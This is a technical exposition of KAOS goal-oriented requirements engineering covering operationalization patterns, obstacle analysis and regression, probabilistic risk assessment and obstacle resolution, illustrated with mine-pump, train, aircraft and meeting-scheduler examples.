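  Op1   DomPre ¬T   DomPost T    ReqTrig C
  Op2   DomPre T    DomPost ¬T   ReqPre ¬C

Bounded Achieve     C ⇒ ◊≤d T
  Op    DomPre ¬T   DomPost T    ReqTrig ¬T S=d−1 (C ∧ ¬T)
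```

The formula P S=k Q means that Q was true k time units ago and P has remained true since.

Immediate Achieve fits other examples from the train and the plane just as well:

| Goal | What the agent must do | What the agent may do only sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| After a wheel pulse, reverse thrust is enabled | Enable it when there is a pulse | Disable it only when there is no pulse |
| After a train is on a block, the block's signal is not at "go" | Set the signal to "stop" when a train is on the block | Set it to "go" only when no train is on the block |
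| After the measured speed is nonzero, the door state is "closed" | Close the doors when the speed is nonzero | Open them only when the speed is zero |

The door goal here is the version with a one-tick delay, which the train controller can realize. Van Lamsweerde's operation for opening the doors already has the speed precondition. The pattern shows that the operation for closing them also needs a trigger.

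The mine's goal that an alarm sounds within d ticks of a critical methane reading is an example of Bounded Achieve. Suppose d is 5 and the reading becomes critical at tick 0. If the alarm is still off at tick 4, the trigger is true and the controller must raise the alarm, which then sounds at tick 5. The controller may also raise it earlier, because the pattern adds no precondition. An eager controller would raise it at once, while a lazy one would wait until tick 4 as the gas builds up.

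The pattern has no second operation, because "eventually" only requires the alarm to be on once. While methane stays critical, a controller could sound the alarm at tick 5, silence it at tick 6, and start a new five-tick wait. The miners would hear the alarm for one tick in six, and the goal would still be satisfied. Keeping the alarm on requires a Maintain goal.

Maintain goals have their own patterns. For the room light that comes on at the first entry, the pattern gives the light-on operation a trigger and the light-off operation a precondition that nobody has made a first entry since the room last emptied. The precondition permits turning the light off, but no trigger requires it, so a light that stays on forever satisfies the goal.

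Analysts can also use the patterns backwards, to recover goals from a document that describes only operations. In an example from Letier and van Lamsweerde, a simple autopilot engages a different mode, which controls the flight-path angle, if the pilot selects an altitude more than 1,200 feet above the current one and presses the altitude button. The autopilot's description gives this rule as a trigger on an operation. The Immediate Achieve pattern turns the trigger into a goal, and the analyst can then ask WHY about that goal. The recovered goal applies only when the flight-path mode is not yet engaged. Because the description lacks the pattern's second operation, analysts need to ask the pilots whether the mode must stay engaged if it was already on.

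Letier and van Lamsweerde proved the patterns without deadlines using STeP and the others by hand. They adapted many of the underlying goal patterns from a collection by Dwyer and colleagues, who had found that 92% of 555 published specifications matched one of their patterns. This is better evidence for the coverage of the goal patterns than for the usefulness of the operationalization patterns, which Letier and van Lamsweerde had tried mostly on case studies from the literature. They warn that the operationalization patterns can yield conditions that are too coarse, so the analyst may have to adapt the result and check it again.

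### When an agent must act and may not

Because analysts operationalize one goal at a time, an operation can collect a trigger from one goal and a precondition from another. KAOS therefore imposes a consistency rule on every operation:

ReqTrig ∧ DomPre ⇒ ReqPre

Whenever the agent must perform an operation, it must also have permission. With several goals, each trigger and DomPre must together imply all the required preconditions.

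The mine pump breaks this rule as soon as methane enters the model. A running pump can set off an explosion, so in *Deriving Non-zeno Behavior Models from Goal Models Using ILP* the pump may be on only when the methane level is not critical. For the goal that the switch is off at the tick after a methane signal is on, Immediate Achieve adds a condition to each operation:

| Operation | From the high-water goal | From the methane goal |
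|---|---|---|
| SwitchPumpOn | Must, if the water signal is on | May, only if the methane signal is off |
| SwitchPumpOff | May, only if the water signal is off | Must, if the methane signal is on |

If both signals are on and the pump is off, the controller is both required to switch it on and forbidden to. If the pump is on, the controller is both required to switch it off and forbidden to. This is a divergence, so the four conditions still pass the logical consistency check, because a mine in which the two signals never coincide satisfies them all. The conditions can be met only if high water and methane never occur together, which no controller can ensure. The consistency rule catches the problem because it has to hold in every state that can arise, including this one.

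Van Lamsweerde's door example has the same flaw unless trains stop only at platforms. If a train halts at a red signal in a tunnel, the controller must open the doors because the train has just stopped, but may not open them because the train is not at a platform. Changing the trigger to "the train has just stopped at a platform" fixes the operation. The pump has no equally harmless fix, because someone has to decide whether preventing flooding or preventing an explosion matters more. Letier and van Lamsweerde trace violations of the rule to conflicts between goals and prefer to resolve them at the goal level.

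### Computing the conditions automatically

Patterns still leave much of the work to the analyst. Alrajeh, Russo and Uchitel (2006), in *Inferring Operational Requirements from Scenarios and Goal Models Using Inductive Learning*, called the derivation manual and tedious, and proposed to have a program learn the conditions from examples. Work on this continued in *Learning operational requirements from goal models*, by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, and Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *Elaborating Requirements Using Model Checking and Inductive Learning*, present a fuller version, which repeats four steps:

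1. A model checker searches for a behaviour that the current operations allow but a goal forbids.
2. An engineer marks the event that should not have happened and supplies at least one example of acceptable behaviour.
3. A learning program proposes preconditions or triggers that rule out the bad example and permit the good ones.
4. The engineer picks one proposal, and the search starts again.

For the goal that reverse thrust is enabled when a plane is moving on the runway, the program generated three possible triggers: the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning, or the wheel pulse is on. Each removes the bad behaviour. Alrajeh and colleagues chose the pulse because it is the only one the autopilot can monitor. But this trigger guarantees the goal only if the expectation that fails on a wet runway holds, and their completeness check allows such expectations as premises.

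The learned conditions may also be stricter than the goal requires, since minimality depends on how varied the engineer's examples are. In the evaluation, Alrajeh and colleagues acted as the engineer. For the London ambulance system, they chose between two proposed triggers by checking which one matched the result of the patterns. The case studies therefore show that the method can reach a known answer, but not how well it would guide an engineer who doesn't already know the answer.

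*Requirements Modelling by Synthesis of Deontic Input-Output Automata* (Letier and Heaven, 2013) aims to derive a software specification from goals automatically, using automata that include permissions. *Automated Goal Operationalisation Based on Interpolation and SAT Solving* (Degiovanni, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2014) keeps the separate conditions on operations but does not need the engineer's examples. Its program computes a short formula that explains why a behaviour violates a goal, then works backwards through the behaviour to find an operation to forbid or require.

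For instance, the model checker finds a behaviour in which the controller switches the pump on while methane is present. The explanation is "methane is present and the pump is on". Just before the operation, methane was present but the pump was off. After checking that the consistency rule will still hold, the program therefore adds "no methane" to the preconditions of SwitchPumpOn.

The mine pump goals already give methane priority, so high water requires the pump only when there is no methane. The new program needed eight rounds of under a second each, compared with about 29 seconds a round for the earlier learning method. In the sixth round, the learning method's trigger for SwitchPumpOn was high water alone, which contradicted the methane precondition from the third round and deadlocked the model whenever there was both high water and methane. The new program's trigger was high water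 without methane, which Immediate Achieve would also give for this goal.

Degiovanni and colleagues tested the program on only two small systems, the mine pump and the nuclear plant's safety injection. The program can also miss a correct set of conditions, because a precondition it adds for one goal may rule out behaviour that another goal needs.

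## How are the conditions that defeat a goal found?

The mine can flood even if its pump controller follows all of its derived conditions, because a corroded water sensor may never signal high water. Engineers use obstacle analysis to look for conditions like this while they can still change the design. Potts introduced obstacles in 1995 as informal scenarios in which a goal fails, and van Lamsweerde and Letier later gave them a logical definition.

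### What counts as an obstacle

An obstacle O to a goal G meets three conditions:

| Condition | Formula | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G | Conditions under which G may still hold |
| Domain consistency | {O, Dom} ⊭ false | Conditions that Dom makes impossible |
| Feasibility | Some behaviour of the agents produces O | Conditions that nothing in the system can bring about |

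Most goals state that something always holds, so an obstacle usually states that something happens at least once. For instance, the negation of P ⇒ Q is ◊(P ∧ ¬Q). The speed sensor's expectation therefore fails if, at any tick, the train is moving and the measured speed is zero.

Without the second condition, any impossible condition would count as an obstacle, because an impossible condition entails everything. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, a device's alarm must be on when the device is running and the pressure is too low. An analyst might propose as an obstacle that the alarm stays off during start-up and that the device is at some moment both starting up and running with the pressure too low. This would violate the goal, but it is impossible because Dom includes the property that the device is never in both modes at once.

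Accounts differ on the third condition. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat it as equivalent to the second. In his 2007 lecture, van Lamsweerde lists it separately and requires the behaviour to come from the environment of the agents responsible for G. *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, his 2012 lecture, goes back to two conditions. The difference matters when Dom is incomplete. If Dom doesn't limit acceleration, a train that goes from standstill to 300 km/h in one tick is consistent with Dom, though no motor or slope could produce that behaviour. Read literally, the 2007 wording also excludes failures by the responsible agent itself, such as a driver who ignores a signal. Yet an obstacle tree in the same lecture leads to regular checks that drivers are still responsive.

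Hazards are obstacles to safety goals, and threats are obstacles to security goals. An obstacle is also the simplest case of a divergence, in which a feasible condition conflicts with a single goal rather than making several goals conflict with each other.

### Why the search starts at the leaf goals

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from leaf goals because people find it much easier to break down what they want than what they don't want. If an engineer starts by negating the high-level goal of safe transportation, the result is "at some point, transportation is not safe", which is too vague to help much. Negating a leaf goal, such as the speed sensor's expectation, gives "the train is moving and the measured speed is zero", and someone who knows the sensor can start listing causes at once.

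Looking for obstacles to the leaf goals is also enough, provided that the refinements are correct and Dom is true. The leaf goals and Dom then entail the door goal, so any behaviour that violates the door goal must violate at least one leaf goal. The converse does not hold, because a train's sensor can be stuck at zero while its doors happen to be closed. An obstacle to a leaf goal therefore endangers the parent goal but does not always defeat it.

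Van Lamsweerde and Letier want the search for obstacles to be exhaustive for safety and security goals, and accept a less thorough one for goals with a lower priority.

### The runway example in full

The reverse-thrust refinement relied on the expectation that a plane's wheels are turning whenever it is moving on the runway. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, who took the example from Jackson, look for obstacles to this expectation using three domain properties:

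```
Expectation   MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

D1   WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut
D2   WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked
D3   WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

O1   ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsOut)
O2   ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsBlocked)
O3   ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)
```

Each domain property yields one obstacle. If a plane is aquaplaning as it moves on the runway, D3 implies that its wheels are not turning, so the expectation fails. O1 and O2 work in the same way with D1 and D2.

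The next step is to find out whether the list is complete. A set of obstacles O1, …, On is domain-complete for G if

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

In other words, if none of the obstacles occurs, the known domain properties guarantee the goal. Suppose that none of the three runway obstacles occurs. A plane moving on the runway then has its wheels out and unblocked, and it is not aquaplaning. But it does not follow that the wheels turn, because D1 to D3 only state what turning wheels require. A plane that meets all these requirements and still has motionless wheels satisfies the three domain properties, avoids the three obstacles and violates the expectation. The set is domain-complete only if Dom also contains a fourth property:

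```
D4   MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning
     ⇒ WheelsTurning
```

Van Lamsweerde and Letier have a completion step that exposes such gaps. The analyst forms a new candidate in which the goal fails although none of the known obstacles is present:

```
O*   ◊(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning
       ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning)
```

If Dom contains D4, O* is impossible and the list is complete. If it doesn't, O* completes the list by definition, but it means only "anything else that stops the wheels", so the analyst has to ask people who know planes what that could be. Adding D4 to Dom would end the search sooner, but it would commit the analyst to the claim that wheels can fail to turn for only three reasons.

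The crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 suggests how risky such a claim can be. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and 2 of the 70 people on board died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*. In his 2007 lecture, van Lamsweerde presents aquaplaning as the obstacle in this crash. The official report, as reproduced in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, describes a somewhat different mechanism. After a warning of wind shear, the crew approached faster than usual. The plane touched down very lightly, and its left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers and thrust reversers therefore deployed about 9 seconds late.

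The textbook condition about turning wheels thus simplifies the real design, and the report's explanation is not among O1 to O3. A touchdown too light to turn the wheels would fall under O*. An analyst who had put D4 into Dom would have declared the list complete without considering that case.

### Regression

The runway obstacles come from a procedure called regression. For an Achieve goal C ⇒ ◊T, it has four steps:

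1. Negate the goal, which gives ◊(C ∧ ❑¬T).
2. Find a necessary condition N for the target, meaning a domain property T ⇒ N.
3. Replace ¬T with ¬N, which gives the obstacle ◊(C ∧ ❑¬N).
4. Repeat with a necessary condition for N, until the obstacle describes a situation that someone can picture and deal with.

Step 3 is valid because T ⇒ N is equivalent to ¬N ⇒ ¬T. If N never holds, T never holds either, so the new formula still entails that the goal fails. A condition that is only sufficient for T would not work, because T can hold without it. For example, a lift from a colleague may be enough to get Ana to a meeting, but its absence is not an obstacle, because she can take the bus.

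Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply the procedure to the step subgoal from the meeting scheduler:

```
Goal       Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊Participates
Negation   ◊(Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ∧ ❑¬Participates)
Dom        Participates ⇒ Holds ∧ Convenient
Obstacle   ◊(Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient
             ∧ ❑(¬Holds ∨ ¬Convenient))
```

*Holds* means that the meeting is taking place. The obstacle occurs if the organiser keeps postponing the meeting and it never takes place, or if it takes place when it no longer suits Ana. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call the second case a last-minute impediment.

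Another round splits this impediment further. A meeting is convenient only if its date and location both suit the participant, so either may have stopped suiting her. The analyst can also go back to Participates and pick a different necessary condition. Ana must have the right date in mind to participate, so another obstacle is that she believes the meeting is on a different date.

Dom doesn't have to contain these properties beforehand. The analyst can ask the people who organise meetings what has to be true for someone to participate, and each answer gives both a domain property and an obstacle. If they leave out a condition, the analysis misses the corresponding obstacle.

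Some obstacles can be split into cases without domain knowledge. In his 2012 lecture, van Lamsweerde considers a car whose handbrake should release itself exactly when the driver wants to start. The design detects this from a rise in motor speed, assuming that the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. By logic alone, an "exactly when" statement can fail in only two ways: here, the motor speeds up without the pedal being pressed, or the driver presses the pedal and the motor doesn't speed up. Asking what could cause the first case leads to the air conditioning, which can raise the motor speed and so release the handbrake when the driver doesn't want to start.

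### Two obstruction patterns

As with refinements, analysts can reuse derivations already proved correct. Van Lamsweerde and Letier verified a catalogue of obstruction patterns with the STeP prover. For example, if a library has one copy of a book and the goal is that a borrower who requests the book eventually gets it, two of these patterns apply.

| | Starvation | Non-persistence |
|---|---|---|
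| Goal | C ⇒ ◊T | C ⇒ ◊T |
| Domain property | T ⇒ P | C ∧ ◊T ⇒ P W T |
| Obstacle | ◊(C ∧ ❑(¬T U ¬P)) | ◊(C ∧ (¬T U (¬P ∧ ¬T))) |
| P in the library | Nobody else has the copy | The request is still pending |
| How the goal fails | Someone else always gets the copy first | The request lapses before the borrower gets the copy |

In the starvation obstacle, the borrower is always without the copy until someone else has it again. The borrower therefore never gets it, because at any tick either someone else has it, which by the domain property means this borrower doesn't, or the borrower is without it by the definition of the obstacle. One step of regression through the same domain property would give only ◊(C ∧ ❑¬P), in which other people hold the copy at every tick. The starvation pattern also covers the more realistic case in which the copy keeps returning to the shelf and leaving with someone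 else.

In the non-persistence pattern, the domain property is that T can happen only if P lasts until T. The pattern is valid, but this property needs checking like any other. If the library lets people renew a lapsed request, a borrower may still get the copy after a lapse, so the lapse is not an obstacle.

Some patterns produce complete sets of obstacles. Suppose the target combines two conditions, such as Ana being informed of a date while it is convenient for her. The pattern for such a target gives three obstacles: she is never informed, the date is never convenient, or both happen but never at the same time. People easily overlook the third when they refine the guard. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's own diagram of obstacles to the meeting goals shows only the first two for this subgoal.

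### Prompts for analysts who don't write formulas

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also turned the patterns and their past experience into informal rules. If an agent needs information to meet its goal, the analyst considers whether the information could be unavailable, late or wrong, and works through the ways in which it could be wrong. For a train controller that needs to know the train's speed, the prompts might produce this list:

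| Prompt | Possible obstacle for the train controller |
|---|---|
| Unavailable | The sensor sends no reading |
| Late | The reading arrives after the doors have opened |
| Wrong when provided | The wheels lock and the sensor reports zero |
| Corrupted | Interference changes the reading on its way |
| Outdated | The controller uses the reading from the last stop |
| Wrong inference | The controller takes a missing reading to mean zero |
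| Confused with another object | The reading belongs to a different train |
| Confused units | The sensor reports metres per second and the controller expects km/h |

Similar prompts cover resources, which may be missing, late, broken or mixed up, and messages, which may reach the wrong place. Another covers conditions that have to last but could end too early, an informal version of the non-persistence pattern. The rules take little effort to use, but van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the results are much less accurate than formal ones and may be incorrect or incomplete.

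They compare these prompts to the guide words of HAZOP, a hazard study in which a team goes through the quantities in a plant's design and considers deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure". Both methods use a fixed list of words to prompt people's imagination. An obstacle prompt starts from a goal, so the analyst already knows what is at stake, whereas a HAZOP team still has to work out what each deviation would harm.

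The formal techniques are closer to fault trees. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at its root and divides it into causes, using AND for causes that must combine and OR for alternatives. An obstacle tree is built the same way, but its root is the negation of a leaf goal. Engineers usually draw fault trees informally with help from domain experts, whereas the branches of an obstacle tree must meet logical conditions. The causes in an AND-refinement must together entail the parent obstacle. In an OR-refinement, each cause must entail the parent by itself, and the domain properties (Dom) must rule the parent out if none of the causes occurs. Checking these conditions can reveal missing branches, but domain experts still have to supply the causes.

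### Generating obstacles automatically

Regression by hand is laborious, and it had no tool support until 2012. In that year, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, combined a model checker with a program that learns rules from examples. Their method repeats these steps:

1. A tool builds a model of all behaviours that the domain properties allow.
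2. The model checker finds one behaviour that violates the goal and one that satisfies it, with the goal's condition C true in both.
3. The learning program proposes conditions that are present in the first behaviour and absent from the second. These are candidate obstacles.
4. An engineer selects those that seem likely and severe, and may add domain properties that the candidates bring to mind.
5. The tool adds the negation of each selected obstacle to the model, and the search starts again. It ends when no behaviour violates the goal.

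The group had earlier used the same combination to learn conditions on operations, but the engineer had to supply the good examples. Here the model checker finds each one by checking the claim that the target never follows C, since any behaviour that refutes this claim is a good example. Every obstacle is also consistent with Dom from the start, because the behaviour it is learned from comes from a model of Dom.

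The paper uses a small example in which the goal is that a train stops at the tick after its signal is set to "stop". It states two domain properties, that a train stops only if its driver is responsive and that it stops only if the signal is visible. In the first round, the model checker finds a behaviour in which the driver ignores the signal, and the program learns the obstacle that the driver is unresponsive. In the second round, the model checker finds a behaviour in which something hides the signal, and the program learns that obstacle too. Alrajeh and colleagues report that the third round finds no violation, so the set of obstacles is domain-complete.

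Those two domain properties alone do not justify this result because, like D1 to D3, they give necessary but not sufficient conditions for stopping. They allow a train with a responsive driver and a visible signal to roll on, perhaps because its brakes have failed. The set is complete only if Dom also contains a counterpart to D4. A tool that reports a complete set may therefore be relying on a domain property that nobody has examined.

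Alrajeh and colleagues evaluated the method on the London ambulance system. It generated all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, and others they had not found. This is evidence of the method's coverage, but the paper gives no totals or running times to indicate how much work it saves. The counterexamples were also useful in themselves, such as one in which an incident was resolved before any ambulance had reached it, which pointed to a domain property that was too weak. Some of the obstacles the program proposed were too general, such as the driver being unresponsive when the signal is not at "stop".

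### Obstacles from the failures of a learned detector

All these techniques start from domain properties, but nobody can write down in advance when a neural network will fail to recognise a person. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents REAL, a framework that provokes failures in a simulator and then looks for the obstacles that caused them.

One method for finding these conditions was tried on an automatic braking system that combines YOLOv5, a neural network that detects pedestrians in images, with a conventional program that brakes when the network reports one. A grammar defines which combinations of pedestrian, surroundings and behaviour a test scenario may contain. An evolutionary search then favours scenarios that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. Failures don't count if the scenario falls outside the conditions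 the system is meant for. The engineers group the remaining failures and, for each group, add an obstacle to a KAOS-style goal model.

| What the experiment varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and location | Unreliable detection of both adults and children |
| Adult or child | No braking for children, because detection confidence was too low |
| Distance and crossing direction | Failures at short distance |
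| Brightness and contrast of clothing | Adults mostly detected, children unreliably |
| Fog at 50% | Children always missed, adults sometimes detected late |

The experiments were small, with 15 runs for most configurations and 5 per type of pedestrian in the fog. Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures into three obstacles: the pedestrian is too small, the pedestrian stands out too little, or visibility is poor. The goal model helps to separate failures caused by size from those caused by poor visibility. Fog contradicts the domain property that the pedestrian is visible, so that property was a hypothesis about the weather. A child is visible on a clear day, so a failure to detect the child is the detector's fault.

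The repairs support this distinction. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced collisions in the scenarios that had failed from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Training on only 50 examples of failures made almost no difference. A larger version of the network was more accurate but took 28% longer per image, and the car still braked too late at short distances. Without retraining, braking gently as soon as the network was 30% confident reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

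The detector missed small pedestrians because of its training, not because of any domain property, and retraining removed this first obstacle. It was therefore not an obstacle in the original KAOS sense, where an obstacle defeats a goal because of facts about the world. An obstacle in REAL may depend on the current version of the software, so the engineers have to repeat the search whenever they retrain the network.

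Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim their list is complete. The search can find only failures that involve factors in the grammar. For example, if pedestrians with umbrellas confuse the detector, the tests won't show it until someone thinks to add umbrellas to the grammar.

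## What can be done about an obstacle once it is known?

A thorough search can find dozens of obstacles, and few organisations have the resources to remedy them all. Analysts therefore estimate how likely each obstacle is and how badly it would affect the most important goals. They then choose a response, which usually changes the goal graph.

### How much an obstacle matters

In *Software Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau (2018) presents a way to calculate this that he developed with van Lamsweerde. A probabilistic goal has a required satisfaction rate, such as 95% of cases, which a regulation or standard may set. It also has a computed satisfaction rate, which the model predicts from the known obstacles. An ordinary KAOS goal has a required rate of 100%.

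"Of cases" refers to the worst case here. The share of possible behaviours that satisfy a goal can depend on the state the system starts from, and the goal's satisfaction rate is the lowest of these shares. If an alarm sounds in time in 90% of the behaviours that start by day and 60% of those that start at night, its rate is 60%. For an obstacle, the rate is the highest share instead.

Experts or past data supply rates for the leaf obstacles only, and the rest follows by calculation. Cailliau's main example is a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel. If the cooling fails, a pump has to supply fresh water on request. Six leaf obstacles can contribute to its failure:

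| Leaf obstacle | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| The pump breaks mechanically | 14% |
| The pump has an electrical fault | 1% |
| The power cabling fails | 2% |
| The backup battery fails | 2% |
| The main power supply is down | 5% |
| The diesel generator fails | 1% |

Each of the first four stops the pump by itself. The last two stop it only together, because either source can power it.

```
Both power sources fail     0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
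Nothing stops the pump      0.86 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.9995 = 0.817
```

If the required rate is 95%, the pump goal's computed rate of 81.7% falls short by 13.3 percentage points. To find the cause, the analyst tests each leaf obstacle alone by setting the probabilities of the others to zero. Mechanical failure alone lowers the rate to 86%, while no other leaf obstacle alone lowers it below 98%. Eliminating mechanical failure would raise the rate to 95.0%, which just meets the requirement.

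This calculation assumes the leaf obstacles are independent. Suppose floods often cause the power cuts and also disable the generator, so that the generator fails in half of the cases where the main supply is down. Both sources then fail in 2.5% of cases instead of 0.05%. The pump goal drops only slightly, to 79.7%, but eliminating mechanical failures would now raise it only to 92.7%, which is not enough. The analyst can correct the model by adding the flood as an obstacle that causes both failures, but only if someone has identified it.

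Goals can share an obstacle too. The pool's water also has to pass through an electric valve, and a power failure, which has a 4% probability, stops both the valve and the pump. If we ignore all other obstacles, each of the two goals has a rate of 96%. The correct rate for both together is still 96%, but multiplying the two rates gives 92% because it counts the power failure twice. Cailliau's preferred method avoids this by first collecting every combination of leaf obstacles that defeats the top goal, then computing the probability that at least one combination occurs.

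His other method works through one refinement at a time, with a rule for each pattern. For milestones and guard introduction, it multiplies the rates of the subgoals. For a case split, it weights them by how often each case arises. For example, if 90% of the people invited to a meeting are staff and the rest are guests, and the scheduler reaches staff 99% of the time and guests 80% of the time, the parent goal has a rate of 97.1%. The preferred method doesn't use these weights and would give 79.2%. Neither method is safe for a model that has both case splits and shared obstacles.

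Even averaging the experts' estimates can change the combined risk they imply. Suppose one expert puts two independent failures at 10% and 20%, and another puts them at 20% and 10%. Both experts imply a 2% chance that the failures coincide, but the arithmetic means imply 2.25%. The geometric means preserve the 2%, but they distort the probability of harm when either failure alone is enough to cause it.

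Cailliau tried the assessment on a car-pooling service with 44 goals and 69 leaf obstacles. The two top goals each required a satisfaction rate of 95%. The computed rate was 37.28% for passengers who need a ride and 81.02% for drivers who offer one. Three obstacles were each enough to push the passengers' goal below 95%: traffic jams at 10%, wrong contact details at 7%, and late passengers at 6%. Of 2,415 pairs of obstacles, 206 were also enough, and all but two of these included at least one of those three obstacles.

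The estimates came from the car-pooling experience of Cailliau and his colleagues, so 37.28% does not measure any real service. Removing the three highest-ranked obstacles would raise the rate only to about 47%, because the other 66 have a large combined effect. An analyst who looks at obstacles one at a time could easily stop too early.

### The possible responses

van Lamsweerde and Letier describe the following strategies. OC stands for the condition that makes the obstacle occur, so the obstacle itself is ◊OC.

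| Strategy | Change to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Refine a higher-level goal differently, without the obstructed goal | People neglect their electronic agendas, so the scheduler asks them for their free dates |
| Agent substitution | Assign the goal to another agent | A participant is too busy to reply, so a secretary does it |
| Prevention | Add the Avoid goal ❑¬OC | Participants forget meetings, so the scheduler sends reminders |
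| Weakening | Rewrite the goal so that the obstacle no longer violates it | The goal covers only people who heard of the meeting in time |
| Domain change | Change the world so that the obstacle cannot occur or no longer matters | The location is inconvenient, so the organiser sets up a video link |
| Reduction | Make the obstacle rarer | A library fines people who return books late |
| Restoration | Add OC ⇒ ◊G | A paper is lost on its way to a reviewer, so the journal sends it again |
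| Weak mitigation | Add OC ⇒ G′, where G′ is a weaker version of G | A participant who cannot come at the last minute sends apologies |
| Strong mitigation | Add OC ⇒ P, where P is a parent goal of G | A mine floods, but the miners have already left |
| Doing nothing | None | A reminder arrives an hour late, which harms nobody |

Prevention creates a goal that someone has to refine and assign, and that goal has its own obstacles, such as an unread reminder. If the domain experts say that OC can never happen, ❑¬OC belongs in Dom rather than among the goals.

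The restoration formula has no deadline, but van Lamsweerde and Letier intend the goal to hold again in the "reasonably near future", so an analyst should add a deadline.

The satisfaction rates help in choosing among the strategies. For the fuel pool, Cailliau considers having software, instead of an operator, request the water. This agent substitution raises the top goal's satisfaction rate from 81.74% to 81.77%. A spare pump raises it to 94.94% if the spare always works, and adds nothing if it never does. Because the spare pump's reliability can change the rate by 13.2 points, obstacles to the spare pump are also worth looking for.

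Countermeasures can also be combined. The six candidates for the pool give 64 possible selections, and 24 of them reach the required 95%. If each candidate costs the same, the cheapest of these 24 selections contain two countermeasures. The best pair, repairing the cooling system and supplying power when the main supply fails, reaches 97.18%. Cailliau's program tries every selection, and the number of selections doubles with each new candidate.

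### Weakening a goal without breaking its refinement

Weakening one goal can break the proof of its parent, so the analyst has to carry the change through the graph. In the meeting scheduler, one obstacle is that Ana hears of a meeting too late to attend. Van Lamsweerde and Letier weaken the step subgoal by replacing Informed with InformedInTime, which means that she has known of the meeting since at least a set number of days before it:

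```
Step, before     Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊Participates
Step, after      Intended ∧ InformedInTime ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊Participates

Guard, before    Intended ⇒ ◊(Informed ∧ Convenient)
Guard, after     Intended ⇒ ◊(InformedInTime ∧ Convenient)
```

The step subgoal is now weaker because it covers fewer situations. If the guard stayed the same, the scheduler could satisfy it by telling Ana the evening before. The step subgoal would then require nothing, and she might never participate. The guard therefore has to be stronger. With both changes, the subgoals again match the guard-introduction pattern, and the parent goal Intended ⇒ ◊Participates still follows.

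A stronger sibling is no help against an obstacle that nobody can prevent, such as a sudden illness. The analyst then has to weaken the parent as well. Suppose the step subgoal ends in Participates ∨ Excused. The parent becomes

Intended ⇒ ◊(Participates ∨ Excused)

and the persistence subgoal changes in the same way. Any higher goal that relied on Ana's presence, such as having enough people for a vote, needs another look. The organisation should agree to this change, because the model now counts a meeting with nothing but apologies as a success.

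### Keeping miners safe in a flooded mine

Strong mitigation gives up the obstructed goal but still secures its parent or a higher ancestor. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's mine example, the pump can keep the mine dry only while the inflow of water stays within limits:

```
Avoid[MinerDrowning]
    Avoid[MineFlooded]
        The pump extracts the water
        The inflow stays within limits      (obstacle: excessive inflow)
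    Avoid[MinerInFloodedMine]               (the countermeasure)
        An alarm sounds
        The miners leave after the alarm
```

If too much water flows in, the mine floods and the goal of keeping it dry fails. But an alarm sounds and the miners leave, so nobody drowns.

The argument depends on timing. In a later version of the example, the miners have ten minutes to get out after the pump fails. That limit keeps them safe only if the water takes longer than ten minutes to become dangerous, so Dom must include that property.

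### Attaching exceptions to a goal

The mine refinement as drawn is not minimal, because miners who are never in a flooded mine cannot drown in it, whether or not the pump works. *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2014) shows how to insert a countermeasure correctly. The first step is to find the countermeasure's anchor, which is the lowest goal above the obstructed one that the countermeasure can still secure. For the evacuation, the anchor is Avoid[MinerDrowning]. The paper at one point gives the flooding goal as the anchor, but this cannot be right, since an evacuated mine can still flood.

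After substitution or weakening, the new goal replaces the obstructed one. After prevention, reduction or mitigation, the obstructed goal stays and the anchor is split into cases. For example, the pump keeps the mine dry if it works, and the miners leave if it fails.

The condition "the pump has not failed" then spreads to the goals below. With a dozen obstacles, a short goal can disappear behind a dozen conditions. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore leave the original goals as they are and attach the exceptions as annotations:

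```
Goal Avoid[MinerDrowning]
  Except PumpFailure then Achieve[MineEvacuated]

Goal Maintain[PumpOnWhenSwitchOn]
  PumpSwitch = on ⇒ PumpMotor = on
  ProvidedNot PumpFailure
```

The "Except" annotation is shorthand for the case split. "Provided" and "ProvidedNot" add a condition to the left side of the implication, and "RelaxedTo" adds an alternative to the right side. "Replaces" records which goal an earlier version of the model had. Analysts can expand the annotations into ordinary goals or convert them back, so they can decide late whether a situation is normal or exceptional.

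Spreading the condition mechanically can produce leaf goals that the responsible agent cannot realize. In the paper's mine example, the pump controller must now turn the switch on when the water is high and the pump has not failed. A controller that cannot detect a failed pump cannot realize this goal. The original requirement, to turn the switch on whenever the controller detects high water, is stronger and still realizable, so the analyst can keep it.

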